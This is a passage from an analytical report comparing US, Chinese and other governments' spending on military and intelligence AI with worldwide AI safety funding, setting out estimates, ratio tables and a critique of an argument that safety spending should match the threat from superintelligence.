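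The third figure comes from the FY2027 budget request, which includes $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a related system that passes targets to weapons. CSIS gives no period for this sum. *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system*, a SpaceNews article reposted by ISS Tracker, gives the period as five years, or about $460 million a year. None of the three figures covers the salaries of the people who use Maven, and NGA's spending on the AI models themselves is not public.

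### Research programmes, speeches and laws

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds risky research for all the intelligence agencies. It is part of ODNI, so its money comes from the national programme. IARPA announces many of its projects publicly so that universities and companies can compete for them. One project, SMART, developed software to search satellite images for signs of heavy construction, and another, TrojAI, looked for hidden sabotage in AI models. The announcements are good evidence of which problems the agencies want solved, but they don't contain enough information to calculate a budget. They also leave out the AI that agencies buy and use every day, which may well cost more than the research.

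Senior officials talk about AI without saying how much they plan to spend on it. In April 2026 Bradley Hansell, DOD's intelligence chief, told a House subcommittee that investment in AI was an important part of the department's plans for FY2027, according to the Department of War's *Department Official Details DOW's Intelligence, Security Priorities*. The statement shows that AI is a priority, but it is consistent with spending either $200 million or $5 billion.

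Congress passes an intelligence authorization act most years, and the amounts it authorizes are in a classified schedule that has the force of law. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes eleven sections on AI but gives no cost for any of them. One would have the NSA's AI security centre share information about threats with AI companies for three years. Others would require a review of how the agencies use AI in choosing targets for lethal strikes, and reports to Congress before an agency uses AI in a new way. The bill would also order IARPA to study whether the agencies' AI could accidentally escalate a conflict. Many of these sections are rules for using AI, so even their full cost would be a poor measure of how much the agencies spend on it.

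The House bill comes closest to describing a change in spending. According to the House Intelligence Committee (2026), it would "significantly" increase funding for the use of the most advanced AI models in intelligence and cyber missions. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) found no further detail on this funding in the unclassified text. Without a starting figure, "significantly" could describe an increase from $50 million to $100 million or from $2 billion to $3 billion. Congress would still need to appropriate the money.

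Even members of Congress who can read the classified schedule may not know the AI total. According to the House bill, the documents agencies send to the committees omit a "significant" amount of intelligence funding, and only one part of the intelligence community has ever passed a full financial audit, although the law has required audited statements since 2014.

### The 2013 leak

The public has seen a detailed breakdown of the national programme once, in August 2013, when the Washington Post published parts of the secret FY2013 budget request that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The request totalled $52.6 billion, which matches the figure ODNI now lists. The CIA had asked for $14.7 billion, the NSA for $10.8 billion and the National Reconnaissance Office for $10.3 billion, together 68% of the total.

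Outside experts had known the total intelligence budget for years, but their estimates for the CIA, the best-known agency in it, were far too low. AI spending is probably harder to estimate than an agency's budget, because AI has no single headquarters or staff and its costs are spread across many programmes. The leaked budget request sorted spending by agency and by aims such as counterterrorism and cyber operations, and AI was not one of the main headings.

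The leaked budget request is too old to show AI's current share, since the agencies wrote it a decade before they could buy modern language models. It also shows what the agencies requested rather than what they spent. Congress provided $52.7 billion, which automatic budget cuts then reduced to $49.0 billion.

### What different AI shares would mean

No public source gives the share of either programme that goes to AI. The table shows what three hypothetical shares would amount to in FY2026.

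| AI share | National programme | Military programme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.8bn | $0.3bn | $1.1bn |
| 3% | $2.3bn | $0.9bn | $3.3bn |
| 10% | $7.8bn | $3.1bn | $10.9bn |

DOD's figures can be used as a rough check. The $1.8 billion that DOD labelled as AI in its FY2025 request was about 0.2% of national defence spending, and the $53.4 billion for AI software and infrastructure was about 4% of the FY2027 defence request. The same shares of the national programme would be roughly $0.15 billion and $2.9 billion. The true share could be higher, because much of intelligence agencies' work is processing information and they do not buy tanks or warships. They do buy satellites, though, and the share might be well above 10% if an analyst counted the full cost of every satellite whose images go through AI software.

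Changes in the published total do not help narrow the range. The national programme grew by $4.8 billion in FY2026, about twice its entire AI spending if AI's share were 3%. The agencies could have doubled or halved their AI spending that year, and the published total would look the same.

### Britain and Australia

Britain publishes a single budget total for its three main intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. This total, the Single Intelligence Account, is more than £3 billion a year. A committee of Parliament examines each agency's spending, but its public reports replace many of the figures with asterisks. In November 2024 the government announced £8.22 million for a Laboratory for AI Security Research, whose partners include GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications. That money is for protecting AI systems from attack, so it doesn't show how much the agencies spend on AI for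 their own work.

Australia is more open and publishes a yearly budget for each of its main intelligence agencies. In March 2022 it announced A$9.9 billion over ten years for REDSPICE, an expansion of the Australian Signals Directorate, its counterpart to GCHQ. The plan includes AI, more hacking capability and about 1,900 new staff, but the government did not give a separate figure for AI. Most of the money for the first four years came from other parts of the defence budget, so adding REDSPICE to earlier defence plans would count that money twice. Australia's example suggests that the American bills to publish a total for each agency would not have revealed the AI share either.

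## Military AI spending in China and other countries

China publishes its total defence budget but no figure for military AI. Outside researchers estimate this spending from finance-ministry accounts and from the bid invitations and contract announcements of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The main estimates range from a few hundred million dollars to about $3 billion a year, and the most widely cited one relies on contracts from 2020. Other governments publish figures for particular programmes, but few of those programmes cover AI alone.

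### The $70 billion claim

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would be spending at least $70 billion by 2020. MIT Technology Review called the origin of the $70 billion "something of a mystery". Jamieson had not said that the money was for research, or even that it was public money, but commentators often treated the figure as government research spending. One article compared it with the $4 billion that DOD reportedly planned to spend on AI research in FY2020. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) wrote that Chinese government spending on AI was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars".

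Chinese government announcements made high estimates of the country's AI spending look plausible. *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* (Colvin, Babou and colleagues, 2019) found that central and local governments had announced large sums for AI, but that nobody could tell how much they were spending or who was supplying the money.

China's guidance funds, which are state-backed venture capital funds, can invest far less than their announced targets. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, listed 48 funds that might invest in AI, with targets totalling $628 billion. They assumed that the funds had raised at most a third of this and that in 2018 they invested at most a fifth of what they had raised. Since the funds also covered many other technologies, AI businesses would have received between $2 billion and $8 billion that year, and only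 a fraction of that would have paid for research.

### The 2019 estimate

Acharya and Arnold, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, started with the finance ministry's report that China had spent 833 billion yuan ($121 billion) on science and technology in 2018. The ministry's line items accounted for only 524 billion yuan. Earlier scholars had presumed that the rest was at least partly military. If all of it was military, and about 60% of it paid for research and development, China spent up to 185 billion yuan ($27 billion) on defence research.

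Acharya and Arnold found no data on how much of China's military research spending went to AI, so they estimated the share from civilian research funding. They searched grants from China's main funder of basic research for AI keywords and found that 3.1% of the money went to AI. They also read the funding calls for a set of more applied national programmes. Of 594 sub-projects, 22 met a strict definition of AI and 85 met a broader one that included robots and "smart" systems. They estimated that 1% to 10% of military research spending went to AI, or $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion in 2018.

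Acharya and Arnold had "very low certainty" in this range and asked readers not to cite such figures on their own. Their main conclusion was that the Chinese government, civilian and military together, had probably spent a few billion dollars on AI research, and at most about $10 billion. Defence spending could also be below the range, which assumes that all the unexplained money was military. They thought that highly unlikely. If only half of it was military, both ends of the range would halve.

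The estimate was still precise enough to undercut the belief that China was far ahead, though it was weaker evidence that the United States led. The top of the range for all Chinese government AI research, $8.4 billion, was less than an eighth of $70 billion. MIT Technology Review pointed out that the United States planned to spend most of its AI research money on defence and so might be outspending China in that area. The comparison depends on the year, because the $4 billion the United States planned for FY2020 was above the estimated range for Chinese defence, while the $1.4 billion for FY2019 was in the middle of it.

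### The 2021 estimate

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), also from CSET, used procurement records instead. The researchers collected 66,207 notices that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between the end of March and the start of December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public announcements of equipment contracts, for items ranging from toilet seats to combat drones. A search for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", found 523 possible AI contracts. The researchers removed 180 that had little to do with AI, such as orders for military education that matched the word "learning". The remaining 343 made up 1.9% of the public contracts.

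Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated the PLA's AI budget by applying this 1.9% share to its spending on equipment. China's official defence budget for 2021 was $209 billion, and equipment had taken 41% in 2017, the last year with detailed data. That implied about $86 billion for equipment, 1.9% of which is $1.6 billion. CSET presents the result as a floor, since research money and classified projects would add to it. For the top of their range, Fedasiuk and colleagues reused the $2.7 billion from 2019.

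The contracts were worth far less than $1.6 billion. Those that listed a price averaged $240,000, so all 343 would come to about $82 million over eight months, or roughly $125 million a year. More than nine-tenths of the $1.6 billion therefore comes from the scaling, which assumes that AI's share of the money equals its share of the contracts. A warship can cost thousands of times as much as one of these AI contracts, so if most of the equipment budget goes on ships, aircraft and missiles, AI's share of the money could be well below 1.9%. It could also be higher, because a keyword search would miss the AI inside a missile if the contract did not mention it. The $1.6 billion is a reasonable guess, but it is too uncertain to be called a "floor".

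Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that China and the United States probably spent about the same amount on military AI. They cited analyses that put DOD's 2020 spending at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for uncrewed and autonomous systems. About a third of the Chinese contracts they examined were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, so it is more accurate to compare Chinese spending with the two American categories combined. That total is $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, which would put the United States somewhat ahead.

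### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

No newer figure seems to have replaced the $1.6 billion estimate. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* still quotes it alongside total military spending for 2025.

The best recent evidence is a larger count of contracts. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, found 2,857 AI-related awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They identified the awards using keywords and language models, and checked a subset of the models' work by hand. The 2,090 awards that listed a value totalled $535.5 million. If the others were the same size on average, the total would be about $730 million, or $365 million a year. This slightly understates even public contracts, because a set of records from early 2023 is missing. From May to December 2024, the number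 of awards was a fifth higher than in the same months of 2023, and their value was an eighth higher.

McFaul and colleagues did not use their total to estimate a full budget, but repeating the 2021 calculation with newer defence figures gives a rough update. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* puts the official 2025 budget at about $246.5 billion and reports DOD's view that real spending may be 32% to 63% higher. If equipment and AI still take the same shares as in the 2021 calculation, the official budget implies $1.9 billion for military AI, and DOD's adjustment raises that to between $2.5 billion and $3.1 billion. The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimates that China spent $158 billion on all military procurement in 2024, which would imply $3.0 billion for AI at the same share.

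All these results use an AI share from 2020, before armed forces could buy modern language models. The true figure could be several times higher, but it is probably below the $53.4 billion that DOD requested for AI software and infrastructure in FY2027. To match that amount, China would have to spend a third of the consultancy's procurement total on AI. The American request covers several years, and Congress has not funded it.

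### What the Chinese notices leave out

Public notices probably leave out the most expensive AI projects. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found none for a major weapons system. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. Requests come before contracts, so adding them to the awards would count some projects twice. The documents are no longer online, so the work will be hard to check or repeat.

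State-owned companies can make a count of military AI spending based on public contracts too high or too low. The PLA's service branches awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 public contracts in the 2020 sample, and state-owned defence companies, research institutes and regional commands awarded the rest. If a state-owned company buys guidance software and builds it into a missile for the PLA, counting both purchases includes the software twice. The count misses software written by the company's own engineers, because no contract notice is published for it.

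China also encourages the PLA to use civilian technology, under a policy called military-civil fusion. McFaul and colleagues examined 338 suppliers with at least two AI contracts and found that nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership. Many advertise products for both civilian and military customers. When the PLA buys such a product, the contract may cover only a small part of its development cost, because private investors and civilian customers paid for the rest. Military spending then understates the capability the PLA gets. The same is true when DOD uses a commercial language model.

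Converting yuan at market exchange rates makes Chinese spending look too small, because a dollar pays for more of an engineer's time in China than in the United States. Adjusting for purchasing power, the Long Term Strategy Group estimates that China overtook the United States in military procurement in 2022, but critics cited by CBS News say the group's method inflates the Chinese figures. Such adjustments are especially uncertain for AI, where the two largest costs may be staff and chips. Staff cost less in China, but advanced chips are sold internationally, and a buyer who has to get around export controls may well pay more for them than an American would.

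### Chinese spending on AI safety

There is much less evidence on Chinese safety funding. Nobody seems to have published even a rough total for the government, companies or foundations. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes in other countries. It is a network of existing organisations and has no known budget of its own.

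Chinese spending on AI safety is also hard to identify because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A grant for AI *anquan* could pay for alignment research, protection against hackers or political content filtering. Only alignment research would clearly count as AI safety research in the narrow sense.

The 2019 grant search offers a starting point for estimating China's AI safety spending. It found $118 million of AI grants for 2018 from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, using 20 search terms such as "reinforcement learning" and "computer vision". None of the terms referred to safety, reliability or alignment, so the amount that went to those areas cannot be determined from the search. Hypothetical shares of 2% and 10% would put the foundation's safety spending that year at about $2.4 million and $12 million. Some PLA contracts might also count as AI assurance,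 since McFaul and colleagues included testing and evaluation technology among the PLA's AI purchases. Any ratio of military AI to AI safety spending for China is therefore unreliable, because the military figure is uncertain and the safety figure is nearly unknown.

### Britain

Spending is easier to compare in Britain, where the government pays for both a large military programme that uses AI and a well-funded safety institute. In May 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced more than £1 billion for a Digital Targeting Web, due in 2027. It is meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces can find and strike targets faster, with AI helping to process the information. The AI Security Institute's planned budgets for 2025/26 and 2026/27 total £126 million. If the ministry spends £1 billion over the same two years, the targeting programme will cost about eight times as much as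 the institute.

Adding two years of spending on Safeguarded AI, the research programme on mathematical guarantees, would raise the safety total to about £156 million and lower the ratio to roughly six to one. The military total is less certain, because the £1 billion also pays for communications and ordinary software, and British forces buy other AI outside it. The government has also given UK Defence Innovation, a new body that brings together several older funds, a protected budget of £400 million a year for new technology of every kind, including AI.

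### The European Union and NATO

EU defence spending was about €381 billion in 2025, nearly double the level of a decade earlier, according to *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a study for the London think tank Chatham House. A growing part of this spending goes to new technology, including AI, but no one publishes how much of Europe's defence spending goes to AI.

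The 2021 law that set up the EU's own European Defence Fund gave it €7.95 billion for 2021 to 2027. That is about €1.1 billion a year, or 0.3% of the €381 billion. The law reserves between 4% and 8% of the fund, or €45 million to €91 million a year, for disruptive technologies, meaning ones that could radically change how armed forces fight. AI shares this money with other technologies, but the fund's ordinary projects, such as drones and command systems, can also include AI. The fund's spending on AI could therefore be lower or higher than the reserved amount.

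NATO members also keep most of their military spending in national budgets. The alliance's best-known source of technology funding is the NATO Innovation Fund, through which 24 member countries are investing €1 billion over 15 years, an average of €67 million a year. The fund buys stakes in startups working on AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and other fields. These investments are meant to earn the money back, so they are not spending in the same sense as a software contract.

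### India and Ukraine

India's defence ministry earmarked 1 billion rupees (roughly $12 million) a year for five years for the Defence AI Project Agency, a dedicated military AI body. The yearly amount is about equal to the American AI testing centre's annual appropriation, and far too small to be India's whole military AI budget. The army, navy and air force can also pay for AI from their own funds.

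For Ukraine, a single contract is more informative than any total. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million. The kits help pilots lock on to targets and get past Russian jamming. Bego describes this as the main use of AI in the war's drones and warns against overstating how autonomous they are. Each kit costs about $1,500, around half of what the US Army expects to pay for a whole small drone. The $1,500 is a rare public figure for the extra cost of adding AI to a drone, which DOD's budget does not list separately. Because the money is American, it belongs in the US total even though Ukraine uses the kits.

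Military AI spending in Israel and Russia is harder to measure. Bego describes Israel's forces as among the most AI-powered in the world and Russia's AI spending as low by global standards, but gives no defence AI budget for either country.

### Private investment in defence technology

Private investment in defence has also grown. Venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Bego also cites a figure of more than $48 billion for all private defence investment in 2025. Both figures include investment outside AI, although large deals for AI and drone companies drove the growth.

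The increase was especially fast in Europe, where venture-backed investment in dual-use AI grew by about 80% in a year. At least five new venture funds for defence technology opened there in 2025, bringing the total to 13. The United States still has about three times as much defence technology investment as the European members of NATO combined.

Investors provide this money because they expect governments to buy the products later. If a start-up raises $100 million to develop a drone and then sells $300 million worth to an army, the sales help to repay the investors, so adding the two figures would count the drone's development cost twice. Investment can also exceed sales for years, or fall sharply if the contracts never come, so it reflects investors' expectations more than military spending.

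The figures below differ in period, status and scope, so they do not add up to a world total.

| Where | What the figure covers | Period | Amount | Status | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Defence AI research | 2018 | 1.8–19bn yuan ($0.3–2.7bn) | Estimate | Finance-ministry totals |
| China | AI-related military equipment | 2020–21 | $1.6bn a year or more | Estimate | Contract notices, scaled up |
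| China | Public AI contracts with a listed value | 2023–24 | $535.5m over two years | Awarded | Contract notices |
| Britain | Digital Targeting Web | Due 2027 | Over £1bn | Announced | Government statement |
| EU | Defence fund's share for disruptive technologies | 2021–27 | €318–636m over seven years | Reserved by law | EU regulation |
| NATO | Innovation Fund, all technologies | 15 years | €1bn | Committed | NATO statement |
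| India | Defence AI Project Agency | Five years | 1bn rupees a year | Earmarked | Government statement |
| Ukraine | AI guidance kits, paid for by the US | 2025 | About $50m | Contract | Company statement |
| US and Europe | Venture-backed defence start-ups | Jan–Oct 2025 | $7.7bn | Invested | Market estimate |

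## How large the gap is under different definitions

The ratio of US military spending to AI safety funding can be 84,000 to 1 or less than 2 to 1, depending on which totals a writer chooses. A reasonable middle estimate for 2026 is that US military and intelligence agencies planned to spend about 2.5 times as much on AI as the world planned to spend on AI safety research, broadly defined, though the true figure could plausibly be from 0.4 to 13 times. Counting only government money on both sides raises the middle estimate to about 50 to 1, because foundations and companies pay for nearly all safety research.

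### An early comparison, from 2015

In *Pentagon Seeks $12 -$15 Billion for AI Weapons Research*, published by the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2015) wrote that a $15 million grant for the new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the launch of OpenAI with $1 billion both paled beside the $12–15 billion that DOD was requesting for AI weapons. The military sum was 800 to 1,000 times the Leverhulme grant, but only about 12 to 15 times the two private sums together. Conn did not say how many years either private sum would last.

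The Reuters report that Conn quoted said the money would fund war gaming, experimentation and demonstrations of new technology, and did not describe it as being for AI weapons. Reuters was covering a speech by Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, about keeping a military lead over Russia and China. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), the $12–15 billion is for testing five ideas: learning machines, computers that help commanders decide, equipment that assists soldiers, teams of people and uncrewed vehicles, and semi-autonomous weapons linked by a network. AI was central to the plan, which partly supports Conn's description. But the examples also included a fighter pilot's helmet display and a bomb that could find its target without GPS, and Work said that only humans should decide to use lethal force.

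DOD's request that followed was much smaller, at $3.6 billion for the strategy in FY2017 and $18 billion over five years, according to Inside Defense. More than $3 billion of the five-year sum was for weapons and concepts for air combat and strikes on surface targets, and more than $6 billion was for classified projects. Work may have been counting more programmes, or more than one year. Using the FY2017 request, the ratio to the Leverhulme grant falls to 240 to 1, and the ratio to both private sums falls to about 3.5 to 1.

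### Seven ratios and their mismatches

Comparisons that use current figures have the same problems. In the table, "foundations" means the $1.8 billion that the main private funders expect to commit in 2026. "All safety funders" adds government institutes and programmes, as well as AI companies' own spending in the broad sense, for a total of $2.2–6.5 billion.

| Military side | Safety side | Ratio | What is mismatched |
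|---|---|---|---|
| FY2026 defence appropriation, $839bn | US testing centre CAISI, $10m | 84,000 to 1 | Everything the military does against one small office |
| Whole US military budget, $800bn | US government safety spending, under $0.1bn | Over 8,000 to 1 | Pay, fuel and ships against research |
| FY2027 defence request, $1,450bn | Foundations, $1.8bn | 800 to 1 | The same, plus a public request against private grants |
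| FY2027 technology request, $102.5bn | Foundations, $1.8bn | 57 to 1 | Several years' equipment against research grants; one country against donors worldwide |
| FY2027 technology request, $102.5bn | All safety funders, $2.2–6.5bn | 16–46 to 1 | The same, with a rough guess for companies |
| AI software and infrastructure in that request, plus 3% of intelligence spending, $56.7bn | All safety funders, $2.2–6.5bn | 9–26 to 1 | An unfunded FY2027 request added to FY2026 money; the 3% is an assumption |
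| Senate committee's additional money for autonomous warfare, $3bn | Foundations, $1.8bn | 1.7 to 1 | One addition in a draft bill against a whole field's donors |

The 8,000 to 1 ratio comes from *A better statement on AI risk*, an anonymous draft of an open letter that uses figures from around 2024 to argue that safety spending should match the danger. The ratio compares public spending within one country, but the $800 billion covers the whole military, of which AI is a small part. The safety figure is also imprecise. The draft's notes list $10 million for the US government's AI safety institute, which would make the ratio 80,000 to 1, and $100–200 million for safety funding worldwide, which would make it between 4,000 to 1 and 8,000 to 1.

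Even the ratio for the whole FY2027 defence request is uncertain. Senator Chris Coons expects the final defence total to be closer to $1 trillion, according to a news summary alongside Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. With safety funding unchanged, that would lower the ratio to about 560 to 1, from about 800 to 1.

The 1.7 to 1 ratio is misleading in the other direction. The $3 billion is for both developing and buying drones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, and it leaves out AI in the rest of the defence budget. Citing this ratio to show that safety funding is nearly level with military funding would be as accurate as citing 84,000 to 1 to show a vast gap.

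### Rules for a fair comparison

AI safety funding is growing so fast that the choice of year can change the ratio several-fold. DOD's FY2026 request for AI and autonomy, $13.4 billion, is 24 times what foundations gave to AI safety in 2025 but about seven times what they expect to give in 2026. The 2026 figure is the better match because nine months of FY2026 fall in that year.

The gap also depends on how many years the money covers. Spreading the $102.5 billion technology request over four years gives about $26 billion a year, which is 14 times the foundations' expected commitments for 2026. But those commitments also cover several years, so comparing them with one year of the request understates the gap. If foundations paid every grant in two equal yearly installments, they would pay out about $1.2 billion in 2026, and the ratio would be 22 to 1.

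The size of the gap depends on whether the military money has been requested, proposed in Congress or received. A department may not get what it requests, and Defense One (2026) listed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group among the programmes with the most to lose if Congress did not pass the reconciliation bill. The group's $54.6 billion request is 30 times the foundations' total, but the House bill's $1 billion for it is only a little over half of that total. If the Senate's $3 billion were added to a similar sum, the group would have about twice as much as the foundations. The foundations' total is eight times the $226 million the group received for FY2026.

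DOD's research accounts are a poor guide to its AI spending, even though they seem the natural comparison for safety research. The Congressional Research Service puts the FY2027 research request at $343.7 billion. That figure includes the whole $53.6 billion drone programme but not the $46 billion for AI infrastructure, which the department put under procurement and operations.

The $7.4 billion for autonomy software and the smaller AI programmes is a better comparison, and it is about four times the foundations' total. The $7.4 billion figure excludes shared computing, so the true ratio is probably higher.

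Comparing a government's military budget with private donations to safety research is little help in judging the government's priorities. A total that includes private spending is still useful for judging how much safety work gets done, as long as a separate comparison covers government money alone.

### The most defensible range for 2026

The best available comparison uses FY2026 for the military and intelligence agencies and calendar year 2026 for safety. It still compares US budgets with worldwide safety funding, and the DOD figure is the amount requested because there seems to be no total for what Congress provided for AI and autonomy.

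The low DOD figure, $1.4 billion, covers software, integration and AI. The high figure, $13.4 billion, adds the full price of drones and other uncrewed vehicles. The middle figure counts a quarter of the vehicle spending as AI, but that share is a guess. The AI guidance kits that the United States bought for Ukraine cost about half as much as a small drone, but AI probably makes up a much smaller share of the price of a large vessel.

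The three figures for intelligence are based on assumed AI shares of 1%, 3% and 10% of the published totals. The middle figure for company safety spending is four times the low estimate and a quarter of the high one. The last column shows how much the ratio changes when one input changes and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Range | Middle | Ratio when only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
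| DOD spending on AI | $1.4–13.4bn | $4.4bn | 1.5–5.5 to 1 |
| Intelligence spending on AI | $1.1–10.9bn | $3.3bn | 1.8–5.0 to 1 |
| Companies' safety spending | $0.28–4.5bn | $1.1bn | 1.2–3.5 to 1 |
| Foundations | $1.5–1.8bn | $1.8bn | 2.5–2.8 to 1 |
| Governments' safety spending | $0.13–0.16bn | $0.15bn | 2.5 to 1 |

The middle values give $7.7 billion for military and intelligence AI and about $3 billion for safety, or 2.5 to 1. Using the end of each input's range that lowers the ratio gives 0.4 to 1, and using the opposite ends gives 13 to 1. Either extreme would require several unlikely guesses to be right at once. If the military and intelligence figures overlap, the true ratio is lower.

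The first three inputs account for nearly all of the uncertainty. Either a published AI total for the intelligence agencies or a rule for how much of a drone's price counts as AI would narrow the range more than perfect information about every foundation and government institute.

A narrow definition of safety roughly doubles the ratio. A little under half of Coefficient Giving's AI grants in 2025 went to technical safety teams. If the same share applies to all foundations in 2026, they will give about $0.8 billion to narrowly defined safety research. Using the narrow estimate for companies as well, the middle ratio is about 6:1 and the full range is 1:1 to 27:1. Some government safety funding pays for routine testing instead of research, so a strictly narrow count would make these ratios slightly higher.

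Other choices on the military side would also raise the middle estimate:

- Adding $3 billion for China, near the top of the published estimates, would make it 3.5 to 1. That adds nothing to the safety side, because no total for Chinese safety spending exists.
- Replacing the DOD figure with GovWin's $20.9 billion count of whole programmes for FY2025 would make it about 8 to 1.
- If Congress had funded the $53.4 billion for AI software and infrastructure and DOD had spent it evenly over four years, the ratio would be about 7 to 1 at 2026 levels of safety spending.

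None of these changes brings the ratio close to 57 to 1, let alone 8,000 to 1. Ratios that high require a much larger numerator, such as a multi-year request or the whole defence budget, or a denominator that leaves out most safety funding.

### Government money on both sides

Governments' civilian safety budgets are too small to change the overall ratio much. The public institutes and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme together cost about $150 million a year. The middle estimate for US military and intelligence AI spending is about 50 times that, with a range from 16 to 180 times.

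Including philanthropy can hide the gap in public funding. The middle estimate gives a ratio of 2.5 to 1 for 2026, but it would be 4.3 to 1 with the foundations' 2025 total, so the whole improvement comes from donors. If they doubled their giving again, the overall ratio would fall to about 1.6 to 1, while the public ratio would stay at about 50 to 1. Foundations can fund the same research as governments, but they cannot require a company to hand over a model for testing.

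Comparing each government's spending on military AI with its own spending on AI safety gives very different results. The British row again uses the assumption that the Ministry of Defence spends £1 billion on its Digital Targeting Web over two years.

| Government | Military side, per year | Civilian safety side, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, FY2026 | $1.4bn requested for software, integration and AI | $55m for all AI work at NIST, CAISI's parent agency | 25 to 1 |
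| United States, FY2026 | $13.4bn requested for AI and autonomy | $10m for CAISI | 1,340 to 1 |
| United States, FY2027 | $13.4bn, a quarter of the request for AI software and infrastructure | $28m requested for CAISI | 480 to 1 |
| Britain, 2025/26 and 2026/27 | £500m for the Digital Targeting Web | £63–78m for the AI Security Institute, without or with Safeguarded AI | 6–8 to 1 |
| European Union | €45–91m for disruptive defence technologies | €8–22m for the AI Office's safety unit | 2–12 to 1 |

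The FY2027 row follows the rules most closely because both figures are requests by the same government for the same year. Its main weakness is that most of the military money is for data centres, while CAISI's is mainly for staff. The two American figures of $13.4 billion match by coincidence.

The European ratio is low because the EU's member states pay for most of Europe's defence. Britain's is low partly because its military figure covers only one programme, the Digital Targeting Web. A closer American counterpart to that programme is the Maven Smart System. The ceiling on its largest contract averages $255 million a year, or 17 to 26 times CAISI's budget, depending on whether that budget includes the federal loan. By this measure, the United States still spends less on safety relative to military AI than Britain does, but only by a factor of about two to four. Comparing Britain's 8 to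 1 with the American 1,340 to 1 would greatly exaggerate the difference.

Small sums can also change the American ratios greatly. Giving CAISI the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress thinks it needs would cut the 1,340 to 1 ratio to 160 to 1. The extra $74 million is about 0.6% of DOD's FY2026 request for AI and autonomy.

Counting the military's own safety work as safety research could also change the ratio. DOD pays for AI assurance, some of which would count under a broad definition, but it publishes no total. The ratio of the $13.4 billion to NIST's $55 million is about 240 to 1. If $100 million of the $13.4 billion were for such work, moving it to the safety side would cut the ratio to about 86 to 1 without any change in what either agency spent.

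## The argument that safety spending should match the threat

The anonymous draft letter behind the 8,000 to 1 ratio uses it to argue that the United States spends far too little on AI safety. The argument has four steps:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, threatens the United States and its NATO allies about as much as all military threats combined.
2. Spending against a threat should roughly follow the size of the threat.
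3. The United States spends about $800 billion a year on its military and less than $0.1 billion on AI safety.
4. American budgets are therefore inconsistent with what experts and the public believe about AI.

The spending figures are still roughly right for US government money. The letter's author attributes the difference to habit, not to American forces also protecting other countries. The author's reason for rejecting that second explanation is that US foreign aid is only about $100 billion a year. This reply is weak because most of the cost of defending allies is in the military budget. But the argument depends mainly on its first two steps.

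### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

The evidence for the first step comes from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute and a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

| Who answered | Median estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.1% | AI kills one in ten people by 2100 |
| AI experts in the tournament | 12% | The same |
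| Experts in other fields | 6.2% | The same |
| General public | 5% | The same |
| AI researchers, 2022 survey | 5% | Advances in AI cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power |
| AI researchers, 2022 survey | 10% | The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI |

The last two rows are a reason for caution. Extinction through losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from advances in AI generally, since the first is one form of the second, yet it got the higher median. The wording of the questions probably affected the answers. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari says possible biases in such surveys include framing, overconfidence and a tendency to pull extreme probabilities towards the middle. Lashkari also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main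 American AI research association, who complained that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about extinction.

The letter argues that even a heavily discounted forecast leaves some risk. It assumes that the military threat is equivalent to an 8% chance of a catastrophe on the same scale as an AI catastrophe. To justify a budget 8,000 times smaller, a sceptic would then have to put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 0.001%. Such a low estimate takes extraordinary confidence. If there is a 0.05% chance that further study would convince the sceptic of a 2% risk, the sceptic's estimate today should already be at least 0.001%, because 0.05% of 2% is 0.001%.

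The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is flawed. The letter cites no forecast of military catastrophe, and any such forecast would estimate the risk that remains after the United States spends $800 billion a year on deterrence. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic defeat this century were 40% without armed forces and 4% with them. An AI risk of 4% would then look equal to the military risk, even though military spending had reduced the risk of defeat by 36 percentage points and nobody knew how much the same spending would reduce the risk from AI.

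### Risk and the risk that money removes

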